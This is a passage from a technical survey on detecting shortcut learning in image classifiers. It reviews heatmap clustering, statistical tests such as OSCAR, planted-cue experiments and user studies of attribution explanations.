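$$\text{sensitivity} = 1 - \left(1 - \frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\right)^n$$

With $L=1$, $\delta=0.05$ and $\varepsilon=0.01$, five evaluations give a sensitivity of 92%. But the number of evaluations needed grows exponentially with the number of features that have to vary together. For ten pixels of a watermark, Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that a sensitivity above 90% takes roughly 20,000 evaluations. Complete and linear methods still do no better than chance, even with the limit on the rate of change.

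In the gated model, a few queries show which variable the output depends on and what controls the switch. At $(1,1,1)$, setting $s$ to 0 changes the output and setting $v$ to 0 does not, while at $(0,1,1)$ the reverse is true. To find the gate, one starts from $(1,1,1)$ and sets $v$ to 0 so that $s$ and $v$ disagree. Switching $c$ to 0 then changes the output from 1 to 0. So few queries are enough only because the three variables are already identified. In a photograph, someone first has to guess which of many thousands of pixels make up the cue, and attributions can still suggest candidates.

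## Grouping the explanations of trained image classifiers

Researchers can look for different strategies in a trained image classifier by comparing its attribution heatmaps across many photographs of one class, even though they have no formula for which strategy it uses on each photograph. If the heatmaps for "horse" fall into distinct groups, the classifier may recognise horses in more than one way. A person can then look at a few heatmaps from each group instead of thousands.

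### Spectral relevance analysis

Lapuschkin and colleagues turned this idea into a procedure called spectral relevance analysis, which they run on one class at a time:

1. Compute a heatmap for every image with layer-wise relevance propagation.
2. Shrink the heatmaps to a common size. They added up the relevance in each cell of a 20×20 grid, and grids from 5×5 to 50×50 gave similar results.
3. Build a similarity graph that links each heatmap to its nearest neighbours (about $\log n$ of them for $n$ heatmaps).
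4. Cluster the graph, using the eigengap (explained below) to choose the number of clusters.
5. Show the clusters to a person, who works out what the images in each have in common and whether it is a legitimate basis for the answer.

For the clustering step, let $w_{ij}$ be 1 if heatmaps $i$ and $j$ are linked and 0 otherwise. Let $W$ be the matrix of these values and $D$ the diagonal matrix that holds each heatmap's number of links. The graph Laplacian is $L = D - W$, and for any list of numbers $y_i$, one per heatmap,

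$$y^\top L\,y = \tfrac12 \sum_{i,j} w_{ij}\,(y_i - y_j)^2$$

This sum is zero only if linked heatmaps have the same number. If the graph consists of $m$ unconnected pieces, each piece can have its own number, so exactly $m$ eigenvalues of $L$ are zero. In real data, a few links usually join the pieces, so $m$ eigenvalues are close to zero instead. The jump to the next eigenvalue is the eigengap. A standard algorithm such as k-means then clusters the heatmaps, using the eigenvectors as coordinates.

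The classifier that relied on a source tag to recognise horses was a Fisher vector classifier, not a neural network. This older design feeds a summary of hand-designed local features into a linear classifier. Lapuschkin and colleagues compared it with a neural network on the same 20 classes of photographs, and the two recognised horses about equally well (average precision of about 80% and 82%).

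The Fisher vector heatmaps for "horse" formed four clusters. The relevance was on the horse and rider in one cluster, on hurdles and other features of riding events in another, and on the source tag in the remaining two, one for portrait-format photographs and one for landscape-format photographs. The neural network's heatmaps formed a single group, and so did the photographs themselves, which suggests that the four clusters reflect something about the Fisher vector classifier.

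Lapuschkin and colleagues then edited the images. When they removed the tag from a horse photograph, the Fisher vector classifier no longer recognised the horse, while the neural network's score hardly changed. When they pasted the tag onto a picture of a sports car in a meadow, the Fisher vector classifier classified it as a horse. These edits show directly that the tag influenced the classifier's output, whereas the evidence for the hurdles comes only from heatmaps.

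The procedure also found a shortcut in the neural network that people had missed when looking through its heatmaps for all 20 classes. The network takes square inputs, so its developers had padded each photograph by repeating the pixels at its edge. For aeroplanes in flight the padding is usually plain blue, and in one cluster of aeroplane heatmaps the relevance was on the top and bottom borders. Padding aeroplane photographs with random noise lowered their aeroplane score more than any other change of padding. Padding pictures of other objects with sky blue raised their aeroplane score. The border probably added a little to the score rather than replacing the intended mechanism, because it was not the network's main evidence for aeroplanes.

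### Ranking a thousand classes

Reading the eigenvalues class by class is impractical for ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes. Anders, Weber and colleagues (2020), in *Finding and Removing Clever Hans*, introduced a score that ranks classes by how clearly their heatmaps separate. For a clustering $C$, let $R(C)$ measure how far apart the clusters are compared with the spread inside them. The score averages this over a set $\mathbb{K}$ of different clusterings of the same class:

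$$\tau = \frac{1}{|\mathbb{K}|}\sum_{C \in \mathbb{K}} R(C)$$

They first tested the score on handwritten digits with a known artefact. For each of the ten digits, they made a dataset in which about 20% of that digit's images had a distinctive colour and everything else was white, and trained a network on it. To measure how much each network relied on the colour, they coloured every image in a validation set and tested the network's accuracy. On uncoloured images, the networks were 98 to 99% accurate.

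Coloured and white examples separated clearly for the digits 0, 1, 3, 6, 7 and 9. For all of these except 1, accuracy on the coloured validation set fell below 30%, so the networks had learned the shortcut. The network for 8 often mistook coloured digits for 8s, but its score was close to zero. The network for 1 had a high score but made comparatively few such mistakes. Even with one simple, known artefact, the separation of the heatmaps did not always match the network's behaviour.

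On ImageNet, Anders and colleagues ranked the classes for a standard network and inspected the 20 highest-scoring classes, the 20 lowest-scoring and 63 random ones by eye. Among the top 20, the score was good at ranking classes with a suspicious feature above classes without one. In the other two groups it did no better than chance, and some classes with very low scores also had artefacts. They found watermarks in pictures of garbage trucks and cartons, and mannequin heads in pictures of stoles.

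High separability does not always indicate a shortcut. When Anders and colleagues divided the heatmaps for "swimming trunks" into 32 clusters, the two that contributed most to the score contained valid pictures of swimming trunks. The third contained men's bare upper bodies, which they counted as a shortcut.

Anders and colleagues also tried to find artefacts from activations instead of attributions. They put a small grey patch on 25% of the aeroplane images in another dataset and looked for outliers in the trained network's activations. The AUROC was about 0.5, no better than guessing. The same method perfectly detected deliberately mislabelled images with the patch. They take this as a reason to use attributions, but they did not test spectral relevance analysis on the same images, so the experiment does not compare the two approaches directly.

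### Neurons that average scores miss

Vu, Nguyen and Thai (2022), in *NeuCEPT*, cluster the activations of selected neurons instead of pixels, to find out whether a network reaches the same answer on different images by different mechanisms. The choice of neurons matters. Suppose one neuron contributes 5 to the "goldfish" score on every goldfish image, and another contributes 2 on half of them and 0 on the rest. Their averages are 5 and 1, so sorting by average attribution ranks the first neuron higher, but only the second distinguishes the two halves.

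NeuCEPT instead searches each layer for a small set of neurons that together carry the most information about the output. In Inception-v3, an ImageNet classifier, it found a neuron that was active for one cluster of goldfish images and inactive for another. A second neuron split the class "bee" in the same way. Neither was among the most active neurons for its class. Vu and colleagues treat activation as the simplest form of attribution, so their example shows that ranking neurons by average activation misses such neurons. The same argument applies to average attribution, but this example does not test it.

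The two goldfish clusters also look different, with single fish in one and shoals in the other. Vu and colleagues see this as evidence that the network processes the two groups differently. But a neuron that detects many fish would produce the same clusters even if the network recognised every fish by the same features.

A controlled test of NeuCEPT is more convincing. One network learned to recognise digits and was then retrained to classify them only as even or odd. Another network learned the even-or-odd task from scratch. If the first network still identifies the digit first, it should have about five mechanisms for "even", one per even digit. NeuCEPT's clusters matched the digits best when there were five clusters, and they matched better in the pretrained network than in the one trained from scratch. Both networks were given the same images, so the difference cannot come from how the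 digits look.

Vu and colleagues also applied NeuCEPT to CheXNet, a network that detects pneumonia in chest X-rays. Overall, 60.6% of its "pneumonia" predictions were correct, but this precision was 91.3% in one cluster of 180 images and 36.7% in another of 150. In the second cluster, the heatmaps highlighted the edge of the image instead of the lungs. This is consistent with a shortcut, though a cluster of difficult cases could also have low precision.

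### When clusters are not strategies

The main objection to this approach is that the clustering has no information about what is in each cell of a heatmap. It put the tagged horse photographs in two clusters because the tag appeared in different parts of the shrunken heatmap, although the classifier did the same thing in both. Suppose two heatmaps each have all their relevance in a single cell. The distance between them is 0 if it is the same cell and $\sqrt2$ if the cells differ, whether one cell contains a horse and the other a tag or both contain horses.

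*Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification* (2025) points out the opposite error, that one shortcut might never form a cluster because shortcuts often vary in position across images. To avoid this, its method divides each image into meaningful segments and records each segment's attribution in a table.

Even if location is not a problem, clusters do not show that a model alternates between mechanisms. Suppose that, for the blending model from the previous section, $\tfrac14 s + \tfrac34 v$, the intended feature is always present ($v=1$) but the cue is present in only a fifth of images. The attributions for $(s,v)$ are then $(\tfrac14,\tfrac34)$ on those images and $(0,\tfrac34)$ on the rest. They form two separate clusters although the model has no gate. The Fisher vector classifier may also be a blending model. When Lapuschkin and colleagues removed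 the tag from one photograph, the relevance on the tag disappeared and the rest of the heatmap stayed the same, which is what we would expect if the tag simply added to the score.

Dreyer, Achtibat and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the (Extra-)Ordinary*, deal with location by measuring the relevance of internal features instead of pixels. For each image they compute how much every neuron in a layer contributed to the predicted class, adding up over positions. They treat each neuron as standing for a concept, such as feathers or water. They then describe the contributions $\nu$ for class $k$ as a mixture of normal distributions:

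$$p^k(\nu) = \sum_i \lambda_i^k\,\mathcal{N}(\nu;\,\mu_i^k, \Sigma_i^k)$$

The centre $\mu_i^k$ of each distribution is a prototype, a typical pattern of contributions. A new image belongs to the prototype whose distribution makes its pattern most likely, and it is an outlier if its pattern is unlikely under every distribution. For the class "carton", the most characteristic feature of the prototype was a Chinese watermark. One group of outliers contained images of cats sitting in cartons, where the network used features of the cat as evidence for the carton.

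Dreyer and colleagues pooled eight related animal classes, fitted eight prototypes and tested whether new images were assigned to the right one. With contributions from layer-wise relevance propagation, 56% to 71% of the images were assigned correctly, depending on the network, compared with 25% to 42% with activations. This is good evidence that attributions separate the groups better than activations do. But the groups were different species, and a network can use the same kind of evidence for a lynx and a tiger, so the test does not show that attributions separate different mechanisms.

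Some of the "sub-strategies" have the same problem, such as flamingos photographed from different angles and distances. Summing over positions removes the effect of where the flamingo is, but a close-up still shows more feathers than a distant view. If changing the flamingo would alter the answer in both cases and changing the background would not, the network is using the same strategy for both views.

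A person also has to interpret the clusters. *Cluster Paths* (2025), which groups images by the clusters their activations pass through from layer to layer, too requires someone to look at the grouped images and guess what they share. People are good at finding something in common among a dozen pictures, and k-means returns as many clusters as the user asks for even if the data have no groups. Inspecting the images doesn't show how often an equally convincing cluster would appear by chance.

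### OSCAR and statistical tests

*Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space* (Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2025) makes this criticism of heatmap clustering and proposes OSCAR, a method with statistical tests. To use OSCAR, one must already suspect a particular shortcut. In one example, the task is to tell whether a person in a photograph has blond hair, and the suspected shortcut is gender.

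OSCAR compares the model under investigation, called the test model, with a balanced model and an attribute model. In the experiment, 9,950 of the test model's 10,000 training images showed blond women or non-blond men. The balanced model learned the same task from data with a much more even mix, and the attribute model learned to predict gender. If the test model relies on gender, it should give importance to the same parts of the image as the attribute model.

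To compare them, Achara and colleagues divide every image into regions, average the attribution in each region and rank the regions from most to least important. The median rank of each region over all test images gives one profile per model, $r_T$, $r_B$ and $r_A$ for the test, balanced and attribute models. All three models might favour the centre of the face, so the method first removes whatever the balanced model's profile can predict. With $\hat r_T$ and $\hat r_A$ as the best linear predictions of the other two profiles from $r_B$, the main statistic is

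$$\rho = \mathrm{corr}\big(r_T - \hat r_T,\ r_A - \hat r_A\big)$$

A permutation test then estimates how likely such a correlation is by chance. It shuffles the region labels 10,000 times and counts how often the shuffled profiles correlate at least as strongly as the real ones.

Achara and colleagues applied OSCAR to face photographs, to chest X-rays (for fluid around the lungs) and to brain scans (for Alzheimer's disease). Sex was the suspected shortcut in both medical tasks. The correlations were 0.85 to 0.97 for faces, 0.76 to 0.92 for X-rays and 0.89 for brain scans. When they added more of the rare combinations to the training data, the correlations became negative for faces and fell towards zero for X-rays. A statistic that reflected only the layout of the images would probably not change with the training data in this way.

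They also found that a model can contain information about an attribute without depending on it. A simple classifier could predict gender from the face model's internal features with an AUROC of 0.98. It did almost as well (0.97) on the balanced model, even though that model had much higher worst-group accuracy.

The most direct evidence comes from an intervention in which Achara and colleagues used the region scores to give less weight to features from shortcut-related regions and more to features from task-related ones. This raised one face model's accuracy on its worst group from 20.8% to 74.8%. When the same scores were shuffled to different positions, accuracy stayed at about 21% on average, so the locations mattered. On X-rays the effect was small, with one network gaining about 4 points and the other losing about 1.

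The permutation test's p-values are probably too small. Shuffling treats the regions as independent, but neighbouring regions have nearly the same value. This is because Grad-CAM, the main attribution method in these experiments, produces only 49 values per image for one of the networks, while some partitions have 256 regions. The resulting smooth maps correlate by chance more often than shuffled ones. The response to the training data is better evidence than the p-values.

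OSCAR also needs aligned images, so that a given region shows the same part of the face or body each time. Its larger limitation for detecting alternation is that it uses each region's median rank across images. Suppose a region ranks first on the 40% of images where a model uses the shortcut and fiftieth on the rest. Its median rank is 50, the same as if the model never used the shortcut. OSCAR detects shortcuts at the level of the whole model, and Achara and colleagues acknowledge that shortcuts confined to part of a dataset may require searching for subsets first.

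*Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* (2026) presents separate maps for several groups of images in collections of X-rays, tissue slides and skin lesions. One version uses k-means, which puts each image in a single group, while another uses non-negative matrix factorisation, which gives each image a weight for every group. Weights seem better suited to a model that relies on several cues at once.

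### Models trained without labels

Many classifiers now build on a model trained on unlabelled data, and classifiers that share such a model can inherit the same shortcut from it. In *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*, Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024) looked for shortcuts in these underlying models directly. The models have no class score to explain, so the researchers explained why a model represents two images as similar. Their method divides the similarity among pairs of features, one from each image.

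They applied it to PubMedCLIP, a medical version of CLIP. The model treated two X-rays of COVID-19 patients as similar largely because both had text on them. A COVID-19 classifier built on PubMedCLIP had a balanced accuracy of 88.6%, but it performed much worse on one of its two image sources. It classified every image from the older source correctly, but gave a false alarm on 40% of the COVID-negative cases from the newer source, which also supplied all the positive ones.

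Ordinary CLIP used a logo to match two pictures of garbage trucks, while two other unsupervised models used the trucks themselves. When Kauffmann and colleagues added the logo to every image in a test of eight truck types, the accuracy of a CLIP-based classifier fell from 85.0% to 80.5%.

Another example from Kauffmann and colleagues shows that relevance in the right place is not enough to rule out a shortcut. A simple detector of manufacturing defects had most of its relevance on the real defects and some on the background. They divided the relevance among spatial frequencies as well as pixels and found that the background part came mostly from fine detail. When they switched to a better method of shrinking the images, which smooths such detail away, the share of defects that the detector missed rose from 4% to 26%. *The Clever Hans Effect in Anomaly Detection* (2020) had earlier found that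 every detector it examined relied on irrelevant features in at least some cases, and that different detectors did so in different ways.

### What observation can show

When a model's true strategy is unknown, a cluster of heatmaps is best treated as a hypothesis about which cue matters and on which images. Comparing the model's performance on images with and without the cue is one way to test the hypothesis without editing anything, but the comparison can mislead. Lapuschkin and colleagues found that their neural network recognised horses more reliably in photographs with hurdles, although its heatmaps highlighted the horse and rider. Photographs with hurdles tend to show horses in mid-jump from the front, so the pose may have helped rather than the hurdles. Matching the images on pose would be one way to control for this.

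Editing the image avoids this confusion if the edit changes only the cue. *Which Modality Decides?* flags an input with an unusual attribution profile and then removes the suspected cue. In one case, removing a marker from a picture of a 7 changed the prediction from 0 to 7. This shows that the marker caused the error on that input, but not that the model has a gate, since a strong cue could also reverse the prediction of a blending model.

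Observation also cannot establish an error rate. When Anders and colleagues checked their ranking of ImageNet classes, they judged whether the images contained a suspicious feature, not whether the network used it. If a class produces no clusters, the network may have no shortcut, may use one whose position varies between images, or may use one on every image. Experimenters can count the misses only in models whose shortcuts they know in advance.

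## Planted-cue tests of whether a model has a shortcut

Researchers can measure how often an explanation method misses a shortcut by creating the shortcut themselves. They plant a cue that predicts the label in the training data and train a model on that data. Because the model might ignore the cue, they confirm that it relies on the cue before checking whether explanations reveal it. A fair test also needs a model that does not rely on the cue, since a method that reported a shortcut in every model would never miss one.

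### Birds on sky and dogs on bamboo

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020), in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, planted their cue in the background. They cut birds and dogs out of photographs, pasted every bird onto a sky and every dog onto a bamboo forest, and trained a small convolutional network to tell the animals apart. When they tested the network on pictures of sky or bamboo without animals, it gave the answer that matched the background 97% of the time, so the background alone was enough to produce an answer. Establishing that the network ignored the animals would also require conflict inputs, such as a bird on bamboo.

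The researchers ran 15 attribution methods on the network and compared the heatmaps with two masks, each representing a correct explanation. One mask puts all the relevance on the background. The other weights this mask by the method's own heatmap for the same background without the animal, in case the network uses only parts of the background. They measured the match with the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares brightness, contrast and local pattern. Identical images score 1, and random heatmaps scored almost exactly 0.

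The methods scored between 0.78 and 0.98 against the weighted mask, and Adebayo and colleagues take these scores as evidence that the methods identify the background cue. Against the plain mask, 13 methods scored between 0.44 and 0.70, and the other two scored below 0.08. VarGrad, one of those two, had the highest score against the weighted mask. It measures how much the gradient varies when noise is added to the image. Its heatmaps may concentrate on a few pixels, whereas a high score against the plain mask requires highlighting the whole background.

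The weighted mask is a weak test because it is built from the method's own output. An edge filter that ignored the network would mark the same leaves and clouds with and without the animal, so it could match the mask over most of the image. Some attribution methods behave much like this filter. When Adebayo and colleagues replaced the weights of an ImageNet network with random values, starting from the top layer, guided backpropagation and several related methods still produced similar heatmaps. (Guided backpropagation is a version of the gradient that passes only positive signals back through the network.) A heatmap that barely depends on the upper layers is poor evidence of what the network learned.

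### Tags, stripes and blur

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, added the missing comparison with models that do not use the cue. Their three tasks were estimating a child's stage of bone development from a hand X-ray, grading arthritis from a knee X-ray, and recognising dog breeds. In each task, they planted one of three cues in the training images of a single class: a hospital's text tag, a pattern of vertical stripes, or a blurred background.

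They confirmed the reliance by adding the cue to images that did not have it. For a model $f$, a cue $c$ and the class $j$ that the cue accompanied in training, their "spurious score" is

$$\Pr\big(f(x+c)\ \text{predicts}\ j \;\big|\; f(x)\ \text{does not predict}\ j\big)$$

where $x$ is an image without the cue and $x+c$ is the same image with it. They called a model spurious if it scored above 0.85 and normal if it scored below 0.1 for every class and all three cues.

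Putting the tag on an X-ray from the wrong age group is a stronger check than showing the network a background alone, because it creates a conflict input, in which the tag and the bones indicate different age groups. The tag identifies only one of the five age groups, so the spurious models must use other evidence to tell the remaining four apart. A high score is therefore consistent with a model that alternates between the tag and the bones, but also with one that blends them and gives the tag a large weight.

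Adebayo and colleagues then compared heatmaps with a mask that marks only the cue. As a rule of thumb, they treated an SSIM of 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and above 0.75 as high. The table gives results for tagged images, with the first number in each cell for models that rely on the tag and the second for models that do not.

| Method | Hand X-rays | Knee X-rays | Dog breeds |
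|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.65 / 0.56 | 0.51 / 0.42 | 0.71 / 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 / 0.53 | 0.49 / 0.48 | 0.76 / 0.73 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.67 / 0.46 | 0.47 / 0.41 | 0.79 / 0.77 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 / 0.61 | 0.76 / 0.63 | 0.88 / 0.81 |

The heatmaps of normal models matched the tag nearly as well as those of models with the shortcut, and for plain gradients on dog breeds they matched it better. The largest gap between the two kinds of model in the table is 0.21. A heatmap that highlights the tag is therefore weak evidence that the model used it.

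In all three tasks, guided backpropagation had the best match for spurious models but also the most false alarms. Despite the false alarms, it was not the worst method here, because it had the widest gap between the two kinds of model in two of the tasks.

The stripes gave results similar to the tag. With the blur, the match for models that relied on it fell to between 0.13 and 0.35, which is weak even though the test assumes that the user knows where to look. (Another table in the paper gives 0.49 to 0.92 for the blur on hand X-rays, but the paper's conclusions agree with the low figures.)

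### Cues that stand out

Some false alarms may occur because a tag is simply a conspicuous thing to put in an image. Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, tested this by training networks to distinguish cats from dogs on three versions of the same photographs:

- In the confounded version, 80% of the dog images and 20% of the cat images had a translucent watermark.
- In the balanced version, half the images of each animal had it, so it carried no information about the label.
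- The last version had no watermarks.

The networks trained on confounded data learned the shortcut. Their AUROC for telling dogs from cats was 0.92 on data like their training data and fell to 0.79 on balanced data. The networks trained on balanced data scored about 0.89 on all three kinds of test data.

Clark and colleagues then added the watermark to test images and applied five attribution methods. They divided the average pixel importance in the watermarked area by the average over the whole image. This ratio was around 2 when the watermark was present and around 1 when it was absent, regardless of the network's training data. Among the networks trained on confounded or balanced data, the presence of the watermark explained 61% to 70% of the variation in the ratio, while whether it had been informative in training explained only 2% to 3%.

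The attribution scores gave the watermark the most importance in the networks trained without watermarks. Some of that importance may be correct, because watermarks lowered those networks' AUROC from 0.90 to 0.87 on balanced data. The importance given to the watermark is harder to justify in the networks trained on balanced data, because it hardly affected their performance. But those networks might need to process the watermark in order to discount it, which would be a real use of those pixels but not a shortcut. The ratio also ignores whether a pixel counted for or against the predicted class, so signed scores might separate the networks better.

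Inverting the colour encoding, so that dark pixels rather than bright ones had high values, changed the results although the pictures contained the same information. Two of the methods, Gradient SHAP and one version of layer-wise relevance propagation, now gave the watermarked area less importance when the watermark was present. We expect this from methods that multiply a gradient by a pixel's value or by its distance from a reference.

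The impossibility theorems allowed for such failures, and these failures occur here in ordinary trained networks. Clark and colleagues therefore question whether the well-known heatmaps highlighting a source tag on horse pictures showed what the classifier had learned. This objection does not apply to Lapuschkin and colleagues' edits, because removing the tag changed the classifier's output.

### Cues that are unknown or absent

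In the tests so far, the user has an image containing the cue and knows what to look for. Adebayo and colleagues contrast this with an engineer who is checking a knee X-ray model before a hospital uses it and doesn't know that the model relies on a tag. She might, by chance, inspect a tagged image, compute a heatmap for the right class and notice that it highlights the tag. Otherwise, she would have to notice something odd in the heatmaps of untagged images.

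Adebayo and colleagues compared the heatmaps of spurious and normal models on images without the cue to measure how likely a user is to notice something odd. If the heatmaps are similar, the user gets no warning. For the tag, the similarity was 0.64 to 0.75 with guided backpropagation and 0.32 to 0.42 with the other three methods. They conclude that none of the methods reveals an unknown tag, but by their own rule of thumb, the lower figures mean that the heatmaps differed considerably. This difference would still not help the engineer, who has no normal model for comparison. The measure also doesn't account for the possibility that two normal models trained from different random seeds might differ just as much.

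Blur is hard to identify as the shortcut, even for someone who suspects it. It covers the whole background, and a heatmap shows which pixels mattered but not which of their properties did. Relevance on the lawn behind a dog could mean that the network uses the grass, the colour green or the lack of focus.

A test for a named property does not need to locate the cue in the image. Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV) starts with images that have the property, such as a hospital tag. It finds the direction in the network's activations that separates these images from others, and measures how a step in that direction would change the score for a class. When Adebayo and colleagues tested for the tag and the stripes, TCAV revealed that models relied on them, but it was less effective for the blur. When they tested only ordinary concepts, such as the parts of the hand that a radiologist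 inspects, the results for spurious and normal models did not differ significantly. The user therefore has to think of the cue before testing for it. Proposing concepts by segmenting images might help, but the segmentation isolated the tag in only 25% of the images they tried and was ineffective for stripes and blur.

The cue may also be missing from the image being explained. Bacha and George (2025), in *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models*, put a red square in the bottom right corner of training images of sheep but not cows, then fine-tuned a network to distinguish the two animals. The network often classified sheep without the square as cows. For one such mistake, the Grad-CAM heatmap mostly highlighted the sheep. The square's absence caused the mistake, but the image contained no square for the heatmap to highlight.

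In principle, a different reference input could help. In the three-variable model discussed earlier, integrated gradients assigned credit to a closed gate when the reference had the gate open. Similarly, if the reference image had a red square in the corner, the method could assign credit to an empty corner. But only someone who already suspected that the square was a shortcut would choose that reference.

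Bacha and George look for the cue in the training data instead. Their method has two steps. First, they measure how similarly a training example and the test example would change the network's parameters $\theta$:

$$S = \cos\big(\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}(z_{\text{test}}),\ \nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}(z_{\text{train}})\big)$$

Here $\mathcal{L}$ is the loss and each $z$ is an image with its label. A small training step on the training example should reduce the loss on the test example if $S$ is positive and increase it if $S$ is negative. The gradient of $S$ with respect to the pixels of the training image then gives a heatmap of the parts of that image that matter for this test image.

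For the misclassified sheep, the most influential training images were sheep with the red square, and their heatmaps highlighted the square. The heatmaps are the important evidence because, if all the training images of sheep had the square, any influential sheep would have had one, whether or not the network used it. But conspicuous squares might also receive high importance for the reasons Clark and colleagues found, so a network trained with squares on both animals would be a useful control.

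A separate test, on small photographs of ten kinds of object, supports the method more generally. Bacha and George kept only the most important 20% of a training image's pixels, took one training step on the result, and measured the loss on the test image. The loss fell by 0.078 on average, but it rose by 0.083 when they kept a random 20% instead.

Adebayo and colleagues had found that influential training images expose a shortcut only if the user has a test image with the cue. The sheep experiment does not need such an image because it starts from a mistake that the missing cue caused, but someone has to notice the mistake first. Adebayo and colleagues also describe how a common check, whether the influential images belong to the same class as the test image, can mislead. Models that relied on a planted cue did better on this check, so a user could easily take the result as a sign that the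 model was working as intended.

### Experiments with people reading explanations

A heatmap can match a mask without helping people decide whether to trust a model. In their 2020 study, Adebayo and colleagues asked 54 people, more than 80% of whom reported experience with machine learning, to act as quality testers for a company that sells animal classifiers. The participants saw photographs of dogs, the model's predicted breeds and heatmaps from plain gradients, SmoothGrad or integrated gradients. They rated the model's readiness for sale from 1 to 5.

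One model was trained on photographs in which each breed had its own background, such as a canyon for beagles and blue sky for chihuahuas. Another had no faults, and the rest had faults such as random training labels or a top layer with random weights. Participants rejected the models with these other faults mainly because they predicted the wrong breeds. The model with the background shortcut presumably predicted the right breeds, since the photographs participants saw had the same backgrounds as the training data, so they had no wrong predictions to alert them to the shortcut.

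The median rating of the shortcut model was 2 with plain gradients and SmoothGrad, compared with 4 for the sound model. These heatmaps seem to have made people more suspicious, although some participants still recommended the shortcut model. With integrated gradients, both models had a median of 3, and the shortcut model's average was slightly higher (3.05 against 2.81). Most participants noticed that the shortcut model's heatmaps did not highlight what they expected, but many did not reject the model for it. The study had no group that saw only the predictions, so it cannot separate the effect of the heatmaps from that of the unusual photographs.

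Adebayo and colleagues (2022) included such a group and also tested whether warning participants about possible spurious cues helps. They recruited 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, and warned one randomly chosen group. Participants saw SmoothGrad heatmaps, TCAV scores, influential training images or no explanation.

People who received no warning gave the shortcut model a median rating of 3 with each kind of explanation and 4 with no explanation. People who were warned gave it a median of 2 with TCAV, 3 with the other two kinds of explanation, and 4 with no explanation. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that only people who had both the warning and TCAV rejected the model.

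The drop from 4 to 3 without a warning was statistically significant, so the explanations had some effect. Influential training images may have just made people more sceptical in general, because they also lowered the normal model's median rating from 4 to 3. SmoothGrad left the normal model's median at 4, which suggests that its heatmaps gave people a little information about the shortcut.

Adebayo and colleagues also cite two studies of other tasks with similar results. Alqaraawi and colleagues (2020) found that heatmaps improved people's understanding of a classifier but were of limited use for predicting its output on new images. In a larger study, Nguyen and colleagues (2021) found that heatmaps were no more effective than showing people the most similar training images.

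### Varying how often the cue appears

Comparing models that rely heavily on a cue with models that ignore it leaves out intermediate cases. Bacha and George covered these by training the same small network on dogs, ships and cars 17 times, with a coloured square on between 0% and 100% of the dog images. As the share increased, the networks soon began to classify ships with the square as dogs, but they still recognised dogs without the square until almost every dog in the training data had one. The two behaviours therefore coexisted over much of the range, which again fits either alternation or blending.

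For each share of dog images with the square, Bacha and George then explained predictions for five ship images that also had it. For each ship, they took the ten training images that most opposed the right answer and measured the proportion of the most important pixels in those images that fell inside the square. This proportion rose with the share of dogs that had the square. Some of the rise could have occurred simply because more training images contained the square. The experiment did not test ships without the square.

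*Hide and Seek* (Tokas, Nair and colleagues, 2026) uses a shortcut-rate test that does not require an explanation to find the planted cue. Its method measures how much a model relies on a concept that the user names, such as smiling. A separate model that connects images with text finds 50 pictures that match the concept and locates the concept in each one. The method then hides that region, for instance by blurring it or filling it with one colour, and records how much the predicted probability falls.

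For the test, Tokas and colleagues planted a solid block of colour in a share $s$ of each class's training images, with a different colour for each class. They varied $s$ from 0% to 100% in steps of 10 points and trained a classifier at each value. They measured its reliance on the block by the gap

$$\Delta(s) = \text{accuracy without blocks} - \text{accuracy with blocks on a share } s \text{ of images}$$

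which starts near zero and becomes more negative as the classifier relies more on the block. If an explanation method works, its scores for real concepts should shrink at the same time.

The average size of the scores from Hide and Seek followed this pattern, with correlations of 0.85 on a collection of faces and 0.82 on one of everyday scenes. For TCAV the correlations were 0.27 and −0.42, neither statistically significant. Another method imitates the classifier with a simpler model built on concepts, and none of its three versions gave a positive correlation on both collections. The paper describes the calculation inconsistently. Its text refers to accuracy without blocks at 4 values of $s$, while the table's caption refers to the gap at 11 values. Both quantities should fall as the shortcut takes over, so the signs are easier to interpret than the exact correlations.

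This approach could help with unknown cues, because low scores for every plausible concept would suggest that the model relies on something else. But a user with one model has no series of classifiers to show what counts as low. The approach could also miss a classifier that alternates, relying on the block when there is one and on the real concepts otherwise. If the pictures used to score the concepts have no blocks, its scores would stay high even though it had learned the shortcut.

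### Foreground-only and shortcut-only images

A direct test of a planted cue needs no explanation method at all. Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, pasted pictures of clothing onto photographic backgrounds and planted one of three cues: a coloured patch in a corner, a type of background that went with each class, or a tint over the whole image. In the training data, the cue matched the class 50%, 80% or 95% of the time. They then tested each network on two kinds of reduced image. Foreground-only images show the clothing on a plain background, and shortcut-only images show the cue without the clothing. The difference in accuracy measures which kind of evidence serves the network better:

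$$\Phi = A_{\text{foreground only}} - A_{\text{shortcut only}}$$

A convolutional network trained with the patch did better on shortcut-only images at all three reliability levels, including 50%, where the patch was right only half the time. When trained with the background or the tint, it mostly did better on foreground-only images at 50%, was close to even at 80% and did increasingly well on shortcut-only images at 95%. So the type of cue mattered as well as its reliability, which fits the earlier finding by Hermann and colleagues that networks can rely more on a less reliable feature if it is easier to extract.

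Dembinsky and colleagues used this test to find out whether training a network to produce better-looking heatmaps also changes the evidence it uses. Two of their training methods penalised attributions that fell outside the clothing or did not match its outline. These methods raised the share of attribution on the clothing by up to 14 percentage points on average. But accuracy on images with randomly assigned cues improved by at most 1.6 points on average, and shortcut use fell only slightly and inconsistently. Adding foreground-only images to the training improved accuracy by up to 4.8 points on average and gave the clearest shift towards using the clothing, though it changed the heatmaps less. A heatmap in the right place is therefore weak evidence that a network has stopped using a shortcut, especially if the training rewarded such heatmaps.

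The experiment with birds and dogs used only one of these two tests. Its pictures of sky and bamboo were shortcut-only images, and it had no foreground-only images to show whether the network could recognise a bird without the sky. High accuracy on both kinds of image would still not show whether a network alternates between the cue and the object or blends them when it sees a complete image.

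## Planted-cue tests of which inputs trigger the shortcut

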